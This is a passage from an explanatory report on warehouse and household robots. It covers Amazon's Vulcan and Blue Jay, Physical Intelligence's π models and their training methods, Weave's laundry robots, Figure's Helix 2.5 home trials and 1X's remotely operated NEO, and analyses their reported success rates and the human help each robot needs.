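Another arm then takes the item from the conveyor and places it in a container called a tote. The system has learned to recognise things, but engineers specified most of how it responds to them. In the team's tests, correcting the movement as it happened raised the success rate from 86% to 91%.

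### Vulcan's field record

Park and colleagues ran the picking system in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. Their detailed figures cover the last three months, when the filter sent it 6,561 requests:

| What happened at the robot station | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arm extracted the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Arm tried and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Software found no acceptable way to pick | 1,246 | 19.0% |
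| Elastic bands stayed closed | 117 | 1.8% |
| System failure | 41 | 0.6% |

The paper's headline success rate of 90.9% counts only the 5,157 requests in which the arm tried to extract something. The share of requests it completed is lower:

4,690 / 6,561 = 71.5%

This assumes that every extracted item also reached its tote, since the figures cover only extraction. The team considered the later steps less risky. People handled the other 28.5%, including the 19.4% that the station rejected because it could not plan how to open the bands or pick the item.

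Even the 71.5% figure overstates how much of the warehouse's picking the robot could do, because the filter had already removed the hardest requests. Amazon designed the system to handle up to 80% of customer requests. If the filter let through that many, the robot would complete about 57% of all requests, leaving about 43% to people. Without the filter, planning failed for more than 60% of the requests that reached the station.

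The software's caution helps to explain both numbers. It rejected a request when it could not identify the item, when something blocked the item, or when every possible grasp risked a collision. If engineers set it to accept more risk, it would probably complete more requests, but its success rate per attempt would fall and it would break more things. Of the failures the team labelled, 308 were missed picks, 121 involved more than one item, 16 were wrong items and seven involved damage. A missed pick wastes time, but a wrong item, such as black earbuds instead of white ones in the same packaging, could reach a customer.

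When planning failed, the station gave up the job, released the pod and reported the failure, and nobody took over the arm remotely. The warehouse software assigned the request to a person at another station, and a mobile robot then had to carry the whole pod there. One awkward item can therefore cause an extra trip across a floor where robots already delay each other, as the DeepFleet researchers measured. This is the main reason Park and colleagues want a better filter.

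The station ran for about six hours each weekday. That comes to roughly 17 requests an hour over the three months, far below the 400 items an hour that the 2016 contest paper gives for a person. The average includes early faults and stoppages, and the station had only one of its two extraction systems until February, so the figure is a poor measure of how fast the arms could go.

These results are from early 2025, and the current version may do better. Hogg (2025) reported that Amazon planned further installations in the United States and Germany in 2026, followed by a worldwide rollout. In the October 2026 interview, Dresser expected Amazon to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. According to Huxiu, Amazon said in its second-quarter earnings call that its total number of arms would more than double during 2026. If the number doubled from a few thousand, arms would still make up only around one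 per cent of the fleet.

### Blue Jay's short life

In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a ceiling-mounted system that coordinated several arms and could pick items, stow them and combine stock in one place. These jobs had previously needed three separate stations. Greenawalt (2025) said in Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, that the system had gone from concept to production in just over a year, while earlier systems had taken three years or more. Engineers had first tried dozens of prototypes in simulation.

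At a test site in South Carolina, Blue Jay could handle about 75% of the types of item that Amazon stores. The rest would still have needed another robot or a person. The figure does not measure how often Blue Jay's grasps succeeded.

Amazon stopped using Blue Jay in January 2026 and moved the staff working on it to other projects, according to Business Insider reporting summarised in TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026). On 25 February the company said in a note added to its original announcement that it no longer used the robot but would keep the underlying technology. The reported problems were high cost, complicated manufacturing and difficulty putting the system into use (Sen, *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months*, 2026).

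None of those reasons involved dropped items. Simulation had shortened development, but a robot that works in one building can still cost too much to build and install in a hundred others. ABC News' *As Amazon expands use of warehouse robots* reported a similar gap in late 2024, when Robin worked in dozens of warehouses but several newer robots were still being tested or had not been widely deployed.

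### Packing orders

Packing also involves handling soft materials. A person or machine has to open a bag or box, put the right goods inside without crushing them, close the package and attach the right label.

A purpose-built packing machine avoids much of the difficulty by controlling what reaches it. Typically, a conveyor delivers the goods in a fixed position, sensors measure them, and the machine forms or closes packaging around them. It repeats a few movements quickly and doesn't need to interpret a cluttered scene, but orders that don't suit it must be packed elsewhere. Amazon uses packing technology alongside Hercules robots at its warehouse in Kent, Washington, which Stroh toured in August 2026 for *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (2026).

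The American company Ultra puts robots at existing packing stations. The robots run π0.6, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, which builds general control models for other firms' robots. Physical Intelligence (2026) published Ultra's own account of the results, which includes a continuous video of a robot packing customers' orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy".

If Ultra measures autonomy as a share of total time, as Physical Intelligence does in its other commercial trial, people controlled the robot for 3.6% of the shift, or about 17 minutes in eight hours. They could still have stepped in often. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives the speed as 165 items an hour, which would be 1,320 in eight hours. The figure is second-hand but fits the scale on Physical Intelligence's chart. If each intervention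 took ten seconds, an assumed length, there would be about 104 of them, or one every 13 items.

Physical Intelligence trained this general model on many tasks, and the developers trained it further for this job before Ultra used it. Adding Ultra's data to the model's original training increased the speed again. Ultra divides the work into smaller subtasks, which helps the model follow each customer's procedure.

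Other trials show more clearly how such models fail. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a robot had to take bags from a pile of 30 and put each into a box within a minute. It commonly picked up several bags at once, dropped one outside the box, or left one sticking out of the top. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes policies that collide with the sides of a bin or get stuck repeatedly grasping at the same item. In one of its sorting tasks, any trial that needed human help counted as a failure. Under that rule, some of the orders that Ultra's customers received intact would also count as failures.

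### Vulcan and Ultra compared

No public test has run a purpose-built arm and a general model on the same warehouse job. Vulcan's picking system and Ultra's packing robots are a rough substitute:

| | Vulcan picking, early 2025 | Ultra with π0.6, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Take a specified item from a crowded compartment | Pack customers' orders at an existing station |
| Speed | About 17 requests an hour, including stoppages | About 165 items an hour |
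| Errors | 9.1% of attempted extractions failed | Success rate given only as a chart |
| Human help | People elsewhere completed 28.5% of requests | Remote staff controlled the robot for about 3.6% of the time |

The two speeds are not directly comparable. Ultra's robot did not have to hold back elastic bands or search for an item behind others, and its figure comes from the company's newest model, while Vulcan's average includes its early faults. Human help was also measured differently, by number of jobs for Vulcan and by time for Ultra, and Vulcan's jobs had already been filtered.

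The two systems differ more clearly in the kind of help they get. When a Vulcan pick fails, the pod makes another trip and a person does the whole job by hand. Ultra's remote staff correct the robot where it stands, so the order doesn't have to move, and their corrections become training data. One person can also look after several robots. With ten robots, each needing help 3.6% of the time and independently of the others, that person would be busy about a third of the time. When a robot needed help, there would be about a 28% chance that another was already waiting or being helped, so some robots would sometimes stand idle. Ultra has not said how many robots each member of its team looks after.

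Vulcan's errors are easier to trace because its engineers can tell whether the network misidentified an item, the software found no grasp or the suction failed, and then repair that part. Ultra argues that a general model improves with more data instead of more engineering hours, which makes it attractive where every customer packs differently. Kahn (2026) reports that Nomagic, a maker of packing robots, has also set up a laboratory for learned "AI brains" and says early use has improved performance considerably.

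The division between the two approaches may not last. Park and colleagues write that Vulcan's remaining failures have become too varied to fix efficiently one at a time, so they have tried replacing its hand-written movements with learned policies. In early tests on real robots, policies trained in simulation succeeded about as often as the existing system and could recover from some near-failures, such as when taking an item from the bottom of a stack. When such a policy fails, there is no faulty line of code to find, so engineers have been recreating real failures in simulation and retraining the policy on them. Each time, they have to make sure it can still do everything it could before.

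## Folding laundry with Physical Intelligence's models

Vulcan's engineers have only begun to replace hand-written movements with learned policies, but the leading developers of laundry-folding robots already rely on learned policies because hand-written rules work badly for cloth. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) still counts folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks robots have attempted, sixteen years after the Berkeley robot folded towels using hand-written rules.

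### Why cloth is hard to fold

Unlike a book, a shirt changes shape every time a robot touches it, so software can't compare it with a stored model. There is also no single correct place to grasp it, as the humanoid maker Figure notes in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*. Most of a crumpled shirt is hidden inside its own folds. A camera may see only a patch of blue that could belong to a sleeve or the back, so the robot has to move the cloth to find out.

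Folding also takes many steps. The robot has to pull one item out of a heap, flatten it, fold in the sleeves, fold the body and put it on a stack. A corner that is slightly out of place early can spoil the final fold. If a shirt needs 20 movements and each goes right 98% of the time, all 20 go right only 67% of the time. A robot that can recover from mistakes will do better, but it learns to do this only if its training includes recoveries.

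### The design of π0

Physical Intelligence published its first general model, π0, in October 2024. It is a vision-language-action model built from two connected networks (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024).

The larger one, PaliGemma, has 3 billion parameters and had already learned from images and text on the web. It can connect the word "sleeve" with part of a picture, but it had never controlled a motor. The smaller one, the action expert, has 300 million parameters and started with no training. It takes PaliGemma's analysis of the instruction and of two or three camera pictures, along with the current angles of the robot's joints, and outputs the movements.

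π0 outputs an action chunk of 50 movements at a time. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, this is one second of motion. The robot carries out the first 25, and then the model receives new pictures and outputs another 50. For each half-second in between, the robot moves without checking the result, as a welding arm does, so it can't react to a slipping sleeve until the next chunk. The calculation itself takes only 73 thousandths of a second on a consumer graphics card, partly because the large network runs just once per chunk.

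### Flow matching, with one number

The action expert starts each chunk with random numbers and adjusts them in ten small steps until they form a movement. This method, called flow matching, is closely related to the way image generators turn noise into a picture.

In training, the program takes a movement A from a demonstration, draws some random noise ε and mixes the two:

x = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε

When τ is 0, x is pure noise, and when τ is 1, x is the demonstrated movement. The number τ measures progress through this calculation and has nothing to do with the robot's clock. The network receives x, τ and the observation o, which consists of the pictures, the instruction and the joint angles. It has to predict v, the direction and speed at which x should change. Training lowers the average squared error

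L = E‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The target is A − ε because x changes by exactly that amount as τ goes from 0 to 1. To produce a new movement, the software starts with fresh noise and applies this rule ten times, with a step size δ of 0.1:

new x = x + δ·v(x, τ, o)

Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, as ε − A, which does not fit their own rule for producing movements. A single number shows the problem. Suppose that the noise is −0.2 and the correct action is 0.8. With the target A − ε, the speed is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0, so each step adds 0.1:

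−0.2 → −0.1 → 0.0 → 0.1 → … → 0.8

With the printed sign, the speed is −1.0 and ten steps end at −1.2. The sign would be right if τ ran from the movement to the noise, and the software did fold shirts, so the error is probably only in the paper.

When the robot is working, the network isn't given A, so it predicts the average of all the directions that fit its inputs. Flow matching still avoids the averaging problem in imitation learning, in which a policy reaches between a towel's two corners. For example, a perfectly trained network might start at −0.2, with the left corner at −0.8 and the right one at 0.8. For the first five steps x drifts towards the middle, to about −0.13, because it is still mostly noise and fits both corners almost equally well. After that the left corner fits better, so x turns back and ends at −0.8. A start at 0.2 would end at 0.8. The random start therefore determines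 which corner the robot reaches for.

### Training π0, and its first folding tests

Black and colleagues trained π0 in two stages. The first used about 10,000 hours of recordings from the company's own robots, covering 68 tasks, along with public datasets. Laundry made up so much of the collection that the team reduced its influence by weighting each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is the amount of data for that combination. A combination with 100 times as much data as another therefore counts only about seven times as much.

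The second stage used a smaller set of careful demonstrations of one task, from about five hours for the simplest tasks to 100 hours or more for the hardest. Each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. A model trained only on careful demonstrations doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes, because it sees so few. The first stage's data includes plenty of mistakes and recoveries, but also a lot of slow and clumsy work.

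In the easiest folding test, a T-shirt lay flat on the table, and the robot had to fold in the sleeves and then fold the shirt in half. π0 did this almost perfectly after only the first stage of training. The harder test began with shirts and shorts crumpled in a bin, and the robot had about five minutes per item. It earned one point each for taking an item out, flattening it, folding it and stacking it, so it could earn half the points without folding anything. With both stages of training, π0 earned more than half of the available points on this and every other complex task, which was better than earlier models could do.

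Each result comes from only ten attempts. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, so these tests could show that the method worked but not how reliable it was.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

The next model, π0.5, came out in April 2025. Physical Intelligence presented it as able to work in new places, and used it to control a wheeled robot with arms, which cleaned up homes that were not in the training data. The model can write a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the pillow", before it outputs the movements for that step. Physical Intelligence trained it on robot recordings, images and text from the web, and examples of how to divide a chore into steps.

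According to Epoch AI, the training data came from about 104 homes. In new homes, the robot put things where they belonged, dropped clothes into laundry baskets and made beds almost as well as a model trained in the test homes. This is good evidence that varied training data can replace training in the home where the robot will work, at least for tidying. But the robot often failed on its first try, and folding a shirt takes more precision than dropping it in a basket, because every edge has to end up in roughly the right place.

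### How π\*0.6 learns from its own attempts

By November 2025 the company had a larger model, π0.6, with a 4-billion-parameter vision-language network and an 860-million-parameter action expert. It still learned by imitation. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) explains that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that it rarely succeeds every time because of drift, the usual weakness of imitation learning.

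The company addresses this with a training method called Recap, which it used to produce the model π\*0.6. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot attempts the task many times while people record whether each attempt succeeded. During some attempts, an experienced operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong, so the recording shows how to recover from that problem. These corrections fix large mistakes but do little for speed, because taking over interrupts the robot and even experts correct it inconsistently.

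A second, smaller network then learns to estimate how well an attempt is going. It is called a value function, and it predicts the number of steps left until success. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so the value V is minus the number of steps left. If V is −1,000, the network expects the robot to finish in 1,000 steps, which is 20 seconds at 50 steps a second. (The real network rescales these numbers to lie between −1 and 0.)

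The training program uses V to check whether each movement beat expectations. It compares the estimate at one moment with the estimate 50 steps later:

advantage = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50

If the estimate of remaining steps falls from 1,000 to 900 after one second of work, or 50 steps, the advantage is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = 50, meaning the robot is one second further ahead than expected. If the shirt slips and the estimate rises to 1,100 instead, the advantage is −150. A movement that goes exactly as expected scores zero.

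The advantage helps find the movement that caused a failure, which can come long before the failure. In the company's example from another task, making coffee, a robot that grips the handle of the coffee filter at a bad angle later struggles to fit the filter into the machine. The output of a good value function drops at the bad grip, so the program marks the grip as the mistake.

The last step is to retrain the policy. Recap keeps all the movements and labels them, rather than discarding the bad ones. Along with the instruction, the model receives the text "Advantage: positive" if the movement scored above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it did not. It learns to imitate both kinds and to tell them apart. When the robot works, the software always supplies the positive label, so the policy outputs the kind of movement that did better than expected. The team usually set the threshold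 so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they raised it until only about 10% did. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that the operator was right.

Amin and colleagues compared Recap with two established methods on T-shirts and shorts, using the same practice data. The first gives more weight to movements with a high advantage, and its policy was reasonably reliable but much slower than Recap's. The second, PPO, is widely used in reinforcement learning, but it stayed stable only with very small updates and improved little. Both completed far fewer garments per hour than Recap.

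The robot improves only between batches of attempts. After each batch, the team retrains the model from its original general version and puts the new version on the robot. People judge the result and reset the table after each attempt. For the mixed laundry task, the team recorded 450 ordinary attempts and 287 with corrections. If each lasted the full 500 seconds that the test allowed, that is about 100 hours of robot time, compared with the tens of thousands of hours used in the first stage.

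### What practice did for folding

Amin and colleagues tested three kinds of folding. The success rates in the first two rows are Epoch AI's figures.

| Test | Time limit | Success rate | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts from a basket | 200 seconds | 95% | 50% more garments folded per hour |
| Mixed laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 75% | More than twice as many per hour, about half as many failures |
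| One orange T-shirt, collar centred and facing up | 200 seconds | 97% | Removed a common mistake |

Epoch AI gives the 75% figure for "harder items like jeans", but the researchers measured it on a button-up shirt, which Epoch AI notes someone had to button beforehand. The model practised on eleven kinds of item, including towels, sweaters and socks, but the paper doesn't show how well it folded each kind.

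If 75% is right and failures halved, the success rate before practice was about 50%. That improvement alone would raise output by half:

garments per hour = success rate × attempts per hour

The robot's output more than doubled, so it must also have made at least a third more attempts per hour. Practice made it both faster and more accurate, which human corrections could hardly have done.

The orange T-shirt started in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of practice almost eliminated the mistake. The paper's main text attributes the improvement to practice alone, with no human corrections. But its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

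The company also ran π\*0.6 for more than two hours without interruption in an unfamiliar home. The model folded 50 items it had not handled before, taking an average of at least 2.4 minutes per item. Epoch AI estimates that the company's robots take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans, and about twenty times as long for an inside-out T-shirt. Slow folding matters less in a home than in a laundry, because the owner can leave the robot to work all afternoon.

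### Folding results since π\*0.6

Specialised versions may soon be unnecessary. The Decoder reports that π0.7, a single model the company announced in April 2026, folds laundry as well as the version of π\*0.6 trained for that task. In March, Physical Intelligence also described a faster way for robots to practise precise movements, which it said needs only a few hours of data.

Another company, DYNA Robotics, has the largest count of folded items. Epoch AI reports that DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, or about 220 a day for each client, and that 99% passed a quality check. Towels of one size are the easiest laundry to fold because they have no sleeves to find. DYNA's improved model also folds shirts of different fabrics and sizes, at about 40 an hour.

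In October, ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) introduced another robot, which its maker says loads washing machines, folds towels, chops vegetables and stocks shelves.

### Weave's robots in laundromats and homes

Weave Robotics, a company in San Francisco, uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold customers' clothes. Its first product, Isaac 0, is a stationary robot that folds the laundry people bring to it. It went on sale in February 2026 for $7,999 with a two-year warranty, or $450 a month. After 18 months, a subscriber would have paid more than the purchase price.

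Buyers also get remote help from Weave employees. When the robot meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it can't correct, an employee takes over for five to ten seconds, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. The employee sees through cameras on the robot's head and wrists. Few people would mind this in a laundromat, but an owner who uses the robot in a bedroom has to accept that a stranger may be looking at the room.

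At Sea Breeze Cleaners, a laundromat, a Weave robot running π0.6 worked without human control 92% of the time. RoboHorizon attributes the figure to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. People controlled the robot for the other 8%, or nearly five minutes in every hour, so one employee could help at most twelve robots.

Physical Intelligence published Weave's own account of the trial. The robots handled long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers as well as T-shirts, in widely varying sizes and fabrics. Weave had already trained the model further on its own recordings. When Physical Intelligence also included those recordings in the model's general training, interventions fell by 50%, and cases where the robot missed the cloth several times in a row fell by 42%.

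The account charts at most 20 interventions for a full load before that change, which means at most ten after it. Ten corrections of ten seconds each would take 100 seconds, which is 8% of about 21 minutes. A robot that needs more than two minutes per garment takes much longer than 21 minutes to fold a full load. So either the corrections in the laundromat lasted longer than the five to ten seconds that Weave mentions to home buyers, or the 92% comes from a different run.

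In July 2026 Weave launched Isaac 1, a wheeled robot without fingers (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*), for $7,999, or $449 a month. Weave intends it to collect dirty clothes from around the home, fold clean ones and put them away, make beds, and pick up toys. The Gadgeteer reports that it runs on its own by default, with remote help when needed, and advises buyers to treat that help as part of the product. It is cheap compared with other home robots, but PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* points out that it is still a major expense for most households.

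Weave said at the launch that its Isaac 0 robots had spent more than 2,000 hours folding laundry and handled over 1,000 pounds of it a week. A New Atlas reporter concluded from these figures that either few of the robots could be at work or they had shipped only recently. Over the roughly 20 weeks since February, 2,000 hours is about 100 hours a week, which two or three robots could do in a normal working week.

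The same figures, a thousand pounds in 100 hours, imply a rough speed of 4.5 kg an hour. If an average garment weighs 200 grams, that is about 23 garments an hour, or one every 2.6 minutes. The true speed may be lower, because the weekly weight probably describes recent, busier weeks while the hours include a slow start. The estimate is still close to the 2.4 minutes or more per item that Physical Intelligence's robot took in its demonstration home, so the company's own test seems to have been a fair guide to speed, at least.

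### Company tests and ordinary laundry

Reliability measured in a test is harder to generalize. Physical Intelligence chose the garments, set the time limits and had people rate the folds. For T-shirts and shorts, the test attempts from each round also became practice data for the next. That is a sensible way to train a robot, but it means the robot practised on the same tables and kinds of garment that the company used to measure it. The company also has reason to publish its best results. It was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in October 2026 and had no revenue yet, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

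The two-hour run in a new home answers part of this objection, since the room and the clothes were both unfamiliar. But it was a single run in one home, and the company chose to show it. The laundromat is a tougher test because customers decide what goes into the basket. Interventions there halved after Weave's recordings became part of the general training, which suggests that the earlier training had left out much of what ordinary laundry contains.

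In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, two of Physical Intelligence's own researchers similarly say that real use exposes limits that benchmarks miss. When the company opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentioned an inside-out garment among the problems its partners had run into.

Another problem was the network connection, which rarely comes up in a laboratory. Most of the partners' robots send their camera pictures to a model in a data centre and wait for the next chunk of movement. If the models still output about a second of movement at a time, a robot that loses its connection has at most a second of instructions left. Stopping mid-fold is safe enough for a laundry robot, but it can't fold anything until the connection returns.

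An outside contest provides a partial check on the method. At the LeHome Challenge 2026, held with a major robotics conference, teams programmed two-armed robots to fold garments. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes an entry that one independent researcher built partly on Recap. The entry came first of 62 teams in simulation and second in the final on real robots, so someone outside the company could use the method and do well. Larchenko cautions that he combined many techniques and did not test which were necessary, so the result can't show how much Recap contributed.

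Epoch AI rated basic laundry folding "validated in lab", two levels below routine commercial use, because no robot had been deployed commercially to fold the full range of everyday clothes. Weave's robots now come close to that range, but with people correcting them. New Atlas complained that Weave sells Isaac 0 in much the same words a company would use for a fully autonomous robot, and that people can't tell how close such a robot is from the fact that a product is on sale.

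Customers care less about the failure rate than about how many garments in a basket are badly folded. In a load of 30, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time leaves one or two for the owner to refold, and folds the whole load without a failure about one time in five. At 75%, the rate for button-up shirts, it leaves seven or eight. Many owners would accept the 95% robot, since a badly folded T-shirt is still clean and takes seconds to fix. A laundromat has to hand over a neat stack every time, so it needs either uniform items like DYNA's towels or someone watching through the cameras.

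## Humanoid robots doing chores in unfamiliar homes

Unlike Weave's stationary Isaac 0, a humanoid that does chores around a home has to find the work, walk to it and position its body so that its hands can reach. To make a bed, it has to pull up one corner of the duvet, then walk round to the other side. Figure, a Californian company, is trying to make its software do this in unfamiliar homes before it offers robots to households. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, already takes orders for a home robot called NEO and relies on remote operators for chores the robot can't manage.

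### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for a test it published in September 2026. Its Figure 03 robot worked there, controlled by Helix 2.5, the company's latest vision-language-action model. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), calls the ability to work in unseen places the "holy grail for robotics".

PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary that reproduces tables from Figure's report, describes the conditions for the tests in 30 homes. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the recordings it used to teach the model the chores. Before each trial, staff scattered toys over the floor and furniture, put down crumpled towels or messed up the bed.

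A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. Depending on the chore, it had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or bring two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet to the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. It had one minute for each toy, three for each towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure.

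Figure ran the same trials with a second model that had never learned from video of people:

| Chore | With human video | Without human video |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying a living room | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last figure as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. The difference is too small to matter.

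Tidying had the lowest success rate, though toys are not necessarily harder to handle than towels. Fourteen toys give the robot fourteen chances to fail. If each toy reaches the basket with the same probability p, whatever happens to the others, the chance of finishing is p¹⁴, so

p = 0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

The same calculation gives 89% for each towel. For the model without human video, it gives 81% for each toy and 54% for each towel. All-or-nothing scoring therefore magnifies the improvement. The success rate for tidying rose eightfold, while the estimated failure rate for a single toy fell by about two-thirds, from 19% to 6%.

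It also makes long lists of chores difficult. If a robot succeeds at 56% of chores and each result is independent, the chance that it completes three in a row is

0.56³ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. With the separate rates for the bed, the towels and the toys, it is 17%, about one attempt in six. The results may not be independent, since a cramped, dark home could make every chore harder and a spacious one could make them all easier. That would raise the chance of finishing all three, but never above the 40% for tidying alone.

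Figure's robot can recover from some mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which it failed to grasp the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. The robot tidied the room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

These data are much better than what humanoid companies usually publish. Figure showed its previous model, Helix 02, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, but did not give an error rate or say how many attempts the footage took, according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. This time, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, which normally means the people judging a trial did not know which model was controlling the robot.

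Even so, Figure chose the homes, the chores and the scoring rules. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has independently tested any of the company's home demonstrations. Figure posted four hours of video, which can't be the whole test, because the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours at five minutes each.

### How video of people can train a robot

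Video of a person contains no motor commands, so software has to work out commands that would produce similar movements. Walking is the simplest case. If a camera on someone's head moves forward 0.3 metres in half a second, the speed is

v = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 metres per second

and a program can attach that number to the picture as a label. Adding the sideways speed and the rate of turning gives a complete steering command. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, the company says that a humanoid learned to turn pictures and spoken or written instructions into such commands from human video alone.

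Hands are more difficult. Software can estimate where a person's wrist and fingers are in each picture, then calculate joint angles that would put the robot's hand in the same place. But the robot's arms have different proportions, and its cameras may be at a different height. Shi, Peng and colleagues correct for both differences in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*. They make the human's view resemble the robot's, convert the human's movements into actions the robot can perform, and train one model on recordings of both people and robots. Humanoids suit this method because they have two arms and view a room from roughly the height of a person's head.

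Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random initial weights, first on Index, its collection of human recordings. It then made three separate versions, one for each chore, and trained each further on examples of its chore from other places. The test was therefore zero-shot for the homes and objects, but not for the chores.

### What Figure pays for the recordings

People make the Index recordings with a phone app while they cook, clean, stock shelves or wait at tables. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that in four months the app reached 264,000 downloads and 44,000 weekly users, who were uploading 30 minutes of video every second. That is 43,200 hours a day, while Generalist had half a million hours in total in April 2026. By September, Index had more than 115,000 weekly users and was receiving 35 minutes of video a second, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet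 Delivered A 6X Jump*.

Automatic filters remove poor recordings before training, and staff look for users who try to cheat the filters. The software then discards clips that closely resemble earlier ones, balances the mix of tasks and adds written descriptions.

Figure had paid its contributors $15 million by the time it announced Index, and planned to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following year. It gave no hourly rate. If people had uploaded 43,200 hours a day for all four months, the payments would have come to just under $3 an hour. People presumably uploaded less at first, so the average hourly payment was probably higher.

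Other companies are buying similar recordings. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women who film themselves doing housework. The start-up Memories.ai recruits gig workers with cameras and says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

### How much of the improvement comes from human video

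Figure used the same network design, training method and examples of each chore for both models but trained only one on Index, so human video very probably caused the rise from 8% to 56%. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, even though trials in the same home are not fully independent.

But the weaker model was easy to beat because it began its chore training with random weights, which developers now rarely do. Helix 02, like π0, began with a network already trained on images and text. Figure's experiment shows that Index is much better than no earlier training, but not whether it is better than web images or recordings from other robots, or worth its cost compared with them.

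Helix 02 learned from data collected where it would work. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that in 30 unseen homes, Helix 2.5 achieved a success rate similar to Helix 02's with half as much data for each chore. If that holds up, a company would not have to record new training data in every customer's home. The two models differed in several ways, so Index may not account for all of the improvement.

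Figure also says that no chore in the test made up more than 1.90% of the Index data, and cites this as evidence that the model learned general skills rather than just practicing these three chores. But that share can still be a lot of practice in such a large collection. At 1.90%, one day's uploads would include about 820 hours of a single chore before filtering.

To find out whether more video would keep helping, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting a robot's next movements. Before training the model with the most data, the company forecast its error from the other models' results and missed by 0.54% of the total improvement. Such forecasts are useful for deciding how much data to buy, but Figure has not shown that chore completion improves as smoothly as prediction error. The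 experiment also did not vary the size of the model.

In the test of Helix 2.5, the robot completed 237 trials with unfamiliar rooms and objects, but none of the chores was new to it. Some people in the industry say that Helix 2.5 does not really generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That criticism is fair if they mean new chores, but goes too far if they mean new rooms and objects.

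Figure says it has not solved the problem of building a general-purpose humanoid. In November, Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but could not promise it. A robot would need to succeed at each chore about 94% of the time to finish twelve in a row even half the time.

### NEO and its operators

1X sells NEO for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026). The robot can't yet work entirely by itself. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) describes an operator in a virtual reality headset controlling it remotely.

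There is no reliable public count of how many NEOs have reached homes, but the number was probably still small in early December. In July, Mielnik expected the first American deliveries at the end of the year. Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, says that NEO "ships to US homes", but in October Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described it as available for pre-order. Computerra wrote later that month that it was already on sale. These accounts are compatible if few or no customers had one by then, because a company can sell a robot months before delivering it.

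Owners therefore have little experience to report. When 1X launched NEO in October 2025, it said the robot would do some tasks on its own, including opening doors, fetching objects and switching off lights. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO that month, an operator controlled every chore. Fetching a bottle of water from a fridge took about a minute, and putting three items in a dishwasher took five. NEO was slow even with a person making the decisions, which suggests that software was not the only limit, though the robot has probably improved since.

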